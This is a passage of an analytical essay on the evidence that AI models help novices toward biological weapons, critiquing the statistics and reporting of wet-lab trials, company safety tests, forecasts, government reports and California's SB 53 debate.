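Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists expected 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 percent, but the groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance.

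The trial's results were far below the forecast of 27 percent. At that rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, and only four did. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points was also too high. But the predicted rise from 12 to 27 percent is a factor of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. The forecasters underestimated how hard the work would be for everyone, though it is still unknown whether they were also wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

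When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimates of biological risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak (including laboratory accidents) in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change is a sensible response to a null result from a study with low statistical power.

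### One trial, two headlines

In one sentence of their abstract, Hong and colleagues wrote that AI "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but was "associated with a modest performance benefit". The first half is slightly too strong, because the data are compatible with a doubling. The second half needs a caveat that the data are also compatible with no benefit. Two writers could each quote one half accurately and give opposite impressions of the trial.

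The Connected Ideas Project, a newsletter about technology, interpreted the results as reassuring. It called them "humbling" and stressed that biology depends on "muscle memory and timing and pattern recognition". That may well be true, but the trial only weakly supports it, because complete beginners did well at growing cells.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* put the most impressive number in its headline. The headline leaves out that 55 percent of the novices without AI succeeded at the same task, so the gain with AI was 14 points. The story itself did report that the study had found no significant overall improvement.

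Scale AI promoted the written-task study with the claim that years of biology study "can, in some cases, be approximated in hours" with AI. That claim depends heavily on the qualifier "in some cases". Novices with AI beat the experts' average on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison, but years of biology study also include a lot of laboratory work.

Even readers who worry about AI sometimes overstate the null result. In "Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?", Rodriguez and colleagues write that the models "failed to uplift" the participants. The trial didn't establish that, because its best pooled estimate was a gain of about 40 percent, with a wide margin of error.

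In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also published by SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience, and that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. Their argument is based on SecureBio scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years, so it is informed opinion rather than a measurement. The cell-growing results give it some support, although over 90 percent of the novices in each group failed to complete the core tasks.

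The METR post is the most balanced reading of the trial. It concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but that the risk can't be judged from trials like this one alone.

### Models from the summer of 2025

A trial's result applies to the models its participants used. New models came out during the Active Site trial, and participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 before it ended. OpenAI alone has since gone from o3 to GPT-6.2, so a policymaker who cites the trial in December 2026 is citing evidence about models several generations old.

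The success rate of the trial's internet-only group is still a useful baseline, because beginners haven't changed much. Null results for AI models go out of date faster than positive ones, because a null result for an old model is weak evidence about a better one. If the trial had found that old models helped a great deal, it would be safe to assume that newer ones help at least as much, unless companies have strengthened their safeguards.

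Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give better advice than earlier models and cope better with badly written questions, so new trials could find more uplift.

Current models look less impressive on *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), which tests whether they can plan the kind of DNA assembly that so many participants failed at. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent overall and, after ten attempts, still had not solved 14 of the 50 tasks that required it to develop a full protocol. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but it missed checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely and a novice wouldn't know to make. Models also did comparatively badly on the questions in *BenchBench-Protocol* (August 2026) that depend on tacit knowledge.

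Neither o3's outranking 94 percent of virologists nor a low score such as 30.6 percent shows whether a model can enable novices to succeed. A model that scores poorly might still help, because a beginner can ask follow-up questions, send back a failed result and try again over several weeks.

Once the forecasters knew the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7 percent of the AI group would finish if someone repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so laboratory results might also improve faster than expected.

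Much of the newer work tests the models without novices. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes an exploratory evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 could carry out by itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* presents a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks that tests how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data.

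In the long run, automation may change which abilities matter in laboratory work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments and operate the instruments. Someone using such a laboratory needs much less manual skill, although people built it, prepared its materials and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner points out that the study doesn't measure how much a novice would gain.

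The biggest gap is that nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial of experts with and without AI, although companies have tested trained biologists on written tasks and the UK's AI Security Institute has published laboratory findings. An expert could catch the wrong advice that misled novices in 2025, and would need less help to do something dangerous. The METR post calls for pilots of such trials now. They would be harder to design, because success is difficult to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure.

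## Company tests and the thresholds they trigger

AI companies have to decide before each release whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Laboratory trials take too long to inform that decision, so the companies run their own quicker tests, mostly written tasks with at most a few dozen participants. They use the results in their safety frameworks, all of which mention biological risk, as Anthropic has pointed out. Other people then cite the companies' decisions as evidence of the risk itself.

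### A hundred and fifty hours of questions

Anthropic's best-known early claims about biological risk date from July 2023, two months before it had a framework. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning Anthropic's model through an interface without the usual safeguards. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though infrequently in most areas. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology "relative to solely having internet access". It thought this effect was probably small at the time but might become a real danger in two to three years.

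The post reports no internet-only control group. Anthropic seems to have known that it needed one, because later in the post it called measuring the speed-up over a search engine a "very important experiment" for the future. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online. Anthropic also withheld the scores from its automated tests because it considered the details "highly sensitive".

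The day before the post appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he wrote that current models could fill in some of the difficult steps toward a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that there was a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years unless developers added suitable guardrails. He offered to brief senators privately and wrote that everyone Anthropic had recently briefed found the results disquieting.

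Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that senators of both parties were alarmed. Accounts of the forecast soon dropped its qualifications. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes it without the condition about guardrails. Amodei may have omitted that condition himself when he spoke, since Reuters also quotes him in words that differ from his written text. The Washington Times (2023) reported Anthropic as warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", which states a risk as a certainty. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* kept the "could" but shortened two to three years to "as little as two years".

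In their GovAI paper, Seger and colleagues cited the blog post for the claim that testing of Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risk". The phrase is vague enough to defend, but it makes a worry about future models sound like a finding about an existing one. A year later, Scott Wiener listed the testimony as part of his "substantial evidence" for SB 1047.

### How a test becomes a safeguard

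Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, starts from a *capability threshold* written in words. In 2025, the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No test measures this directly, so the company chooses several substitute tests and gives most of them a numerical cut-off. If the results are low enough, Anthropic *rules out* the capability and releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. Otherwise it adds stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters that block dangerous biology conversations and tighter security against theft of the model.

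According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company must apply the stricter safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it.

Suppose the maker of the chatbot in the radio trial had promised to lock the product unless it could show that beginners get little help from it. The trial's interval ran from -14 to +34 percentage points, which includes a large benefit, so the company would have to apply the lock. Anyone who cited the lock as proof that chatbots teach radio repair would be wrong, because the lock would be a precaution and would add no evidence to the trial's findings.

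In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It wrote that it had not determined whether the model required them and that it might remove them later. TIME's headline, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, is accurate in a sense, but "triggers" suggests that the model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI did something similar two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability under its own framework. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The label is unfortunate because people will repeat "High" without explaining that it means "possibly high" here.

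Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the companies' tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but also that Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards. These conclusions are compatible because a company can have good reason to take precautions against a danger it hasn't shown to exist.

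### The Opus 4 trial

In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, and 63 percent for the group with Opus 4. Every participant made errors that Deloitte counted as critical failures.

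Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had multiplied scores by 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. The threshold of 5 was an odd choice because the control group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4.

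The card gives the scores as 63% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 25% ± 13%, but doesn't say what "±" means, which is the sort of omission that reporting checklists are meant to prevent. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, half the width of a 95 percent confidence interval, or the standard error of the average. Each meaning gives a different interval for the ratio. If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average scores with and without AI, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are their standard errors, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

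√[(*s*₁/*m*₁)² + (*s*₀/*m*₀)²]

If 13 is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, each average has a standard error of 13/√9, or about 4.3 points. The formula then gives about 0.187. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by *e* to the power of 1.96 × 0.187, which is about 1.44, gives an interval of 1.8 to 3.6. These are the results for all three meanings:

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 (2.53) | Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
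|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half of a 95 percent interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The intervals for Opus 4 all include 2.8, so "unable to rule out" was a fair description of the result. A company that only compared 2.53 with 2.8 would have cleared the model. Even assuming the narrowest interval, a model with a true ratio of 3.2 would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring under 2.8 in a trial this small.

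Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar and released it with ordinary safeguards. The trial supports that conclusion if "±" means a standard deviation, because the top of the interval is then 2.5. With the other two meanings, the trial couldn't rule out a ratio above 2.8 for Sonnet 4 either.

The trial provides better evidence that Opus 4 helped people write plans than of whether the model crossed the threshold. The 38-point gap is statistically significant under the first two meanings and borderline under the third. TIME quoted Jared Kaplan of Anthropic as saying that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search, which is reasonable for this written task.

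Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored above the cut-off on one of two long virology tasks and between the upper and lower cut-offs on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

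Few competitors published anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic. (OpenAI's entry is "None", presumably because its 100-person trial tested the older GPT-4.) A company that publishes an unfavorable result can therefore look more dangerous than one that publishes nothing.

### A cut-off based on four plots

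Another problem is that the cut-off itself can be uncertain, as Amazon's are. Gupta and colleagues tested for material uplift and for whether AI-assisted plans were likely enough to work. For the second test, they asked graders to estimate each plan's chance of causing mass casualties, and compared the average with a cut-off based on real plots.

For biology, the researchers found 89 historical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. None had caused 100 casualties, the minimum that the study's scenarios aimed for, so the researchers counted the four that had caused at least ten. That share, about 4 percent, became the cut-off. The AI-assisted biological plans averaged 2.6 percent, so the researchers counted them as below it.

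The historical rate is based on only four cases, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 11 percent, which includes 2.6 percent. If the researchers had kept to the standard of 100 casualties, the historical rate would have been zero, and any plan with a chance of success would have exceeded it.

The 2.6 percent is the average estimate from the technical graders. The operational graders, who were specialists in terrorism, organised crime or security, put the chance at 19.6 percent on average. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure. The higher one, or the midpoint of about 11 percent, would have put biology well above the cut-off.

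The radiological result is less sensitive to these choices. Both groups of graders gave an average of 21 percent. The cut-off of 2 percent comes from a single plot out of 42, but even the top of its interval is only about 12 percent. (The evidence of material uplift is less clear. The rule required improvement both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans, but the paper's text describes a significant radiological gain only for plans written from scratch.)

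### When the line moves

By late 2025, Anthropic was also testing for a higher threshold, the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, it asked biologists with PhD-level expertise to write a complete protocol for recreating a difficult virus. It registered two warning signs in advance: an average score more than twice the control group's, and fewer than 4.5 critical failures per protocol out of a possible 18. Neither warning sign appeared, as the average score was 1.97 times the control group's and there were 5.8 critical failures per protocol.

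Ten people used Opus 4.5 and eleven did not. The average score with the model was 0.668, so the control group must have averaged about 0.339. The threshold was twice the control average, or about 0.678. The Opus 4.5 group would have reached it with an average one percentage point higher, which is the difference made by one of the ten people scoring ten points higher.

Anthropic wrote that reaching a test's cut-off does not automatically mean that a model has reached the capability threshold, and it considered other tests before deciding that Opus 4.5 did not need the next level of safeguards. This approach is sensible, but it also means that nobody should cite the 1.97 figure as proof that the model was safely below the threshold.

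The trial of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in April 2026 had 28 participants, but it is easy to cite as having 33 because another five entries came from AI systems working without a participant. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. People with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 on the grading scale, compared with 0.37 for the six without AI.

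Mythos Preview's ratio was about 1.7, lower than Opus 4.5's 1.97, although Mythos Preview is a much more capable model. The groups were tiny, and participants in the Mythos Preview trial had three days instead of four, so comparing the ratios is a poor way to judge which model is more dangerous.

Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. That would have been a warning sign by the threshold of 4.5 that Anthropic had registered for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic had since lowered the threshold to 1.8, so the result didn't count as notable. It had said in the earlier card that it might update the threshold, and the new one is defensible, since a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. However, Anthropic doesn't mention in its description of the new trial that the result would have been a warning sign by the old threshold. The change probably had little practical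 effect in this case, because Anthropic applied strong biological safeguards to Mythos Preview anyway.

### From "unable to rule out" to "has"

When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, it largely stopped describing tests as ruling a capability in or out. It now uses the name *CB-1* for the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, and *CB-2* for the threshold for novel weapons with catastrophic potential.

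Anthropic's wording about known weapons has become firmer with each generation of models. The company found it "hard to be confident" about whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1. For both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, it wrote "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 1, 2026, it wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities".

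"Treat as having" describes a policy, while "judge that the model has" is a claim about the model. Citing the Opus 4 decision as proof that the model crossed a threshold overstates Anthropic's position, but by September 2026 it was also possible to understate it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, says that Anthropic "already treats" the model as having these abilities, which is weaker than what the company had written.

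The definitions have also changed. Anthropic acknowledged that on a "very literal reading" of CB-2, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to the relevant groups simply by making them more productive. It applied a narrower reading and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. A claim that a model has or hasn't crossed CB-2 should therefore include a date.

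The two to three years Amodei gave ended in July 2026, and the results are mixed. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, reported that the company's model had given novices some uplift in a small study, but that even the best AI-assisted plan contained mistakes that would lead to failure. In summer 2025, novices in the Active Site trial were no more likely to complete the laboratory tasks with AI than without it. In 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* stated that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor.

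Anthropic's prediction was fairly good about the general direction. Models went, roughly on schedule, from unreliably filling in some steps to being able, in their developer's view, to help people with basic training make a known weapon. But no published trial shows AI filling in "all the missing pieces". In April 2026, trained biologists using one of the strongest models still couldn't write a protocol without critical failures. Anthropic is also judging its own prediction, largely on tests it designed.

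Amodei's forecast described what could happen without guardrails, and companies have added them, so the lack of AI-enabled biological attacks doesn't refute it. Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, are one underlying system (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

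### What companies keep back

Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of which dangerous questions a model answers well could tell attackers where to start, and publishing example answers would be more dangerous. Testing models for nuclear risks is even more restricted. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models but gives the company only high-level results, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

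But secrecy also makes readers rely on a company with a stake in the answer. A reassuring result can spare the company the expense of stricter safeguards, while an alarming one can make its product look powerful or help it argue for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. These incentives don't prove that a company has skewed its results, but they are reasons for someone else to check them.

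Companies could safely publish much of what an outsider needs to interpret their tests, such as the number of participants, how they were assigned to groups, how widely their scores varied and what "±" means. Anthropic published average scores and approximate group sizes for Opus 4, so it could probably have published some of its test scores in 2023 too. Leaving out such details can cause confusion. Gupta and colleagues' table of earlier studies lists the finding of Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 as "no significant uplift" and the statistical method as "not specified". Peppin and colleagues had described the same company's result as "minor uplift" of unclear significance.

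Safeguards can also reduce what companies publish. Under its 2026 framework, Anthropic may "go into less detail" about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the company already has the necessary protections in place. Policymakers still need the answer after the company has less use for it, because they also have to decide what to do about open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

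Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tested Opus 4.5 before its release, including for chemical and biological risks. For Mythos 5.1, however, the outside review found that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of those risks. The reviewers agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but were uneasy that this judgment depended so heavily on a few people. Some of the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons.

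Two arrangements from late 2026 give outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

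Embedded evaluators could resolve much of the conflict between secrecy and disclosure, because someone who has seen the raw scores can say whether "unable to rule out" is a fair summary without publishing anything dangerous. That would have been valuable in 2023, when senators could ask for a private briefing but the public had only Anthropic's account. The evaluators will help with biology only if they examine the biological tests, and none of the four organisations is mainly a biosecurity group.

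## How government reports combine the studies

Few legislators read company test results, and most rely on official reports that condense dozens of sources into a page or two. Researchers call this *evidence synthesis*, which means combining the findings of separate studies into one conclusion. Medical reviewers usually follow a written procedure in which they search for every relevant study, grade its quality, and pool results only when the studies measured the same thing. Official reports on AI depend more on the judgment of expert panels. Because there are so few misuse studies, one mistake in combining them can change the conclusion.

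One such mistake is counting the same study several times. Suppose a reviewer finds six documents about the radio trial, including a talk, a journal article and two policy papers, and counts them as six separate trials. The estimated gain is still 10 percentage points, but the confidence interval shrinks by a factor of the square root of six, from between -14 and +34 points to between 0.2 and 19.8. It no longer includes zero, so the gain looks statistically significant, even though there is no new data.

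It is also a mistake to average results that measure different things. In a study described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol by 4.7. In the Active Site trial, novices' odds of completing all the core laboratory tasks were about 0.8 times as high with AI as without it. Averaged on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios, these two results give about 1.9, but "AI nearly doubles the odds" would be a poor description of either study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies "should not be compared directly", although it compares two of them itself a few paragraphs earlier, which is hard to avoid in a review.

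Report summaries also tend to leave out uncertainty. A full paragraph on a study has room for its sample size and confidence interval, but a writer with only half a sentence usually keeps just the finding.

### "Studies have shown"

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, was one of the first official reports to cover AI and biological weapons. *Frontier AI* says "studies have shown" that AI systems "may provide instruction on how to acquire biological and chemical materials". The footnote lists one study, the MIT classroom exercise, which was about viruses.

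The sentence is fair apart from the plural and the mention of chemicals. The chatbots pointed students to information about obtaining viruses, and "may provide instruction" doesn't imply that anyone could have followed the instruction.

The paper relies even more heavily on another source. Its passage on biology and chemistry has sixteen footnotes, and six of them cite the same report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation. All six list the report as "forthcoming", so readers couldn't look it up when the paper came out, and the version that the government updated in April 2025 still lists it that way. The government used the report in a balanced way, citing it for the claim that AI can help design experiments, but also for the claims that experts disagree about the risk and that new kinds of laboratory work still face significant barriers. But a reader who took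 the six footnotes for six sources would be making the same mistake as the reviewer of the radio trial.

Three paragraphs after "Studies have shown", the government acknowledged that it was unclear whether AI added anything to a web search, because "studies do not yet control for this". That was accurate in October 2023. In the introduction to the same chapter, the government was much more confident, claiming that frontier AI will "almost certainly" keep making it easier for less sophisticated attackers to get started. That claim covers cyberattacks and disinformation as well as weapons, and its footnote cites another UK government document.

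### The institute's novices

Two years later, the UK had its own results from tests of more than 30 AI systems. The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, ran the tests and presented the Trends Report as a summary of its own work rather than a review of the field. The institute's statement that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with help from a language model attracted particular attention.

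The institute attributes this to "internal studies". Alongside the claim, it doesn't say how many novices took part, what they had to do, how many succeeded, or whether anyone attempted the same tasks without AI. It says it hopes to release more of these results.

Readers can learn very little about uplift from the sentence without a comparison. In the Active Site trial, some novices who had only the internet succeeded at each laboratory task, so a language model evidently isn't always necessary.

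The institute added that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or the most determined people may have both asked more questions and worked harder. The novices were not randomly assigned to interact more or less with the model, so this finding can't separate the two explanations. In the Active Site trial, heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells.

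The 4.7 figure for writing protocols is much better evidence. It comes from a comparison with a group that used only the internet, and the institute gives a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. It doesn't give the sample size next to the figure, but a reader can estimate a minimum. If this is a 95 percent interval, the standard error of the odds ratio's logarithm is

ln(7.9 / 2.8) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.265

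In a simple comparison of two groups, the square of the standard error of the log odds ratio equals the sum of 1 divided by each of four counts: the successes and failures with AI, and the successes and failures without it. The smallest study consistent with the reported value has about 132 protocols in each group, or roughly 265 altogether. Some people may have written several protocols, so there may have been fewer participants than protocols. The study was probably still not tiny, and the institute undersold it by omitting its sample size.

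Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the odds ratio of 4.7 as "almost five times more likely". An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when success is rare. If 10 percent of the internet-only group wrote a workable protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 34 percent of the group with AI did, or about three and a half times the rate. If 30 percent of the internet-only group did, the figure with AI would be about 67 percent, or just over twice the rate. The institute doesn't give the internet-only group's percentage, so readers can't tell which example is closer to the actual result.

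Transformer also reported that the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory. The institute had checked only "select protocols" there, to make sure that its grading scale worked. It describes those protocols as AI-generated, so they may not have included any by the non-experts. The institute probably contributed to the confusion in its own summary, where it left out "select" and wrote that protocols written by AI models "have since been proven feasible to implement in a wet lab".

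The institute discloses more about its tests of the models themselves. Its biology and chemistry quizzes each had more than 280 questions, and it usually ran each task ten times per model. The summary's claim that AI is up to 90 percent better than experts at troubleshooting can also mislead, but the body of the report gives enough detail to interpret it. Experts scored 44 percent on the biology questions, so a score 90 percent higher is about 84 percent. Both scores are for answering questions about failed experiments, and other AI models graded the answers.

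### The international reports

The most prominent synthesis is a series of reports that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers.

The International AI Safety Report's wording on biological weapons has varied. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described "growing evidence" that AI was lowering some barriers to such weapons for novices and experts, but called the real-world impact unclear. An October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), called the evidence base "limited and contested", with many studies lacking peer review or independent replication. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that controlled studies and new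 benchmarks suggested AI could provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone". It added that "larger studies are needed to confirm these results".

All three descriptions are defensible, but a speechwriter could choose whichever one suited the argument. The 2026 sentence also combines controlled studies with benchmark scores. Controlled studies can compare AI with the internet, but a model's benchmark score allows that comparison only if people using just the internet take the same test. As for confirmation, the Active Site trial found no significant gain in laboratory work, although the smaller study of computer tasks found large gains.

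Bengio and colleagues wrote that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that their models would meaningfully help novices, the reason the companies themselves had given. They also warned that companies and researchers report their tests in varying detail or withhold the results, and that most tests cover a single tool, while a real project might use several. They concluded that it was "unclear whether these evaluations under- or overestimate risk".

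The table shows what accompanies each of the main claims in the text:

| Report | Claim | Sample size | Comparison | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | AI may explain how to acquire materials | Not given | None | "May"; lack of controls admitted later |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Novices can succeed in the laboratory with AI | Not given | Not given | None |
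| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | AI raises the odds of writing a workable protocol | Not given | Internet only | Interval of 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | AI helps substantially more than the internet | Not given | Internet only | "Larger studies are needed" |

### From company documents to SB 53

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three prominent academics to report on how California should govern advanced AI. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. In the final version, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that evidence that AI contributes to the risk of novices making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "has grown, even since the release of the draft". They continued, "Frontier AI companies' own reporting reveals concerning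 capability jumps across threat categories."

They supported this with five company documents and one benchmark. Two of the company documents date from February 2025, before the draft, so they can't show any increase since then. In one, OpenAI rated its risk levels as "Medium", which doesn't show an increase. In the other, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards. A third, from Google, was about a warning threshold for cyberattacks.

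Bommasani and colleagues also cited two company documents. In April, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon be able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues mistakenly wrote the opposite, that Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards "were not needed". They also cited Anthropic as saying that Opus 4 had helped users find dangerous biological knowledge and sources of nuclear-grade uranium, but they didn't say how much further those users got than they would have with a search engine.

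The benchmark was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" without mentioning the test's format. The test is the only one of the six sources that didn't come from a company describing its own model, and it tested models rather than novices.

The claim that evidence had grown was still correct. The benchmark was new, and so was the small trial behind Anthropic's decision, in which people wrote better plans with Opus 4. But both assessed written answers. The Active Site trial, which used o3 and Opus 4 among other models, was only starting that summer.

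A more cautious assessment appears a page earlier in the report. Bommasani and colleagues placed AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence", called the current level of evidence "inconclusive", and advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk. They based that assessment on the January 2025 international report. After receiving more than 60 responses to the draft, some about the current evidence for risks, they added several paragraphs on new evidence, along with the firmer sentence.

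Senator Scott Wiener's new bill, SB 53, drew on the report. His statement appears in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a July hearing. Wiener said the working group had emphasized "the growing evidence for risk of severe harm", and he accurately quoted its examples, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". In the report, those examples come just after the phrase "unclear but growing evidence", from which Wiener dropped "unclear".

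The committee's staff also cited the MIT exercise, two years after it came out. They wrote that the chatbots "generated detailed protocols" for non-expert attackers, although the students had run out of time to ask for step-by-step help. They did say that chatbots might enable such attacks "at least in theory".

In September, the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) repeated Wiener's statement for senators about to vote. A few pages later, it printed a letter from the bill's sponsors, a group of advocacy organisations. The sponsors quoted the same passage but kept the word "unclear", which Wiener had left out, and wrote that the bill would help gather more evidence about these risks.

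After the legislature passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the "has grown" sentence and the one about company reporting in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The office introduced them by claiming that leading AI companies "and researchers" acknowledge increasing risks of catastrophic damage. On weapons, though, the researchers had mostly been summarising what the companies had said, so the two groups had not reached the same conclusion separately, as the wording suggests. The quotation ended before the list of sources, so readers of the release saw "capability jumps" but not "Medium" or "could not rule out".

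When Newsom signed the bill on September 29, the California Governor's Office (2025) described the working group's report as based on "an empirical, science-based analysis" of AI's capabilities and risks. Newsom had used nearly the same words when he assigned the work a year earlier. The working group described its methods more modestly, writing that the science of testing AI was immature and that it therefore also counted historical cases, simulations and reasoned analysis as evidence.

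Very little of this chain rests on independent data. The companies produced their own test results, and the working group, the committees, Wiener's office and the governor's office added no new measurements. Only the Virology Capabilities Test came from outside the companies. Agreement between the official reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same people worked on them. At least four members of the California team also helped write the January 2025 international report. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a senior adviser to the international reports, both reviewed California's draft and the UK's 2023 paper. This overlap is normal in a small field and probably made each report better.

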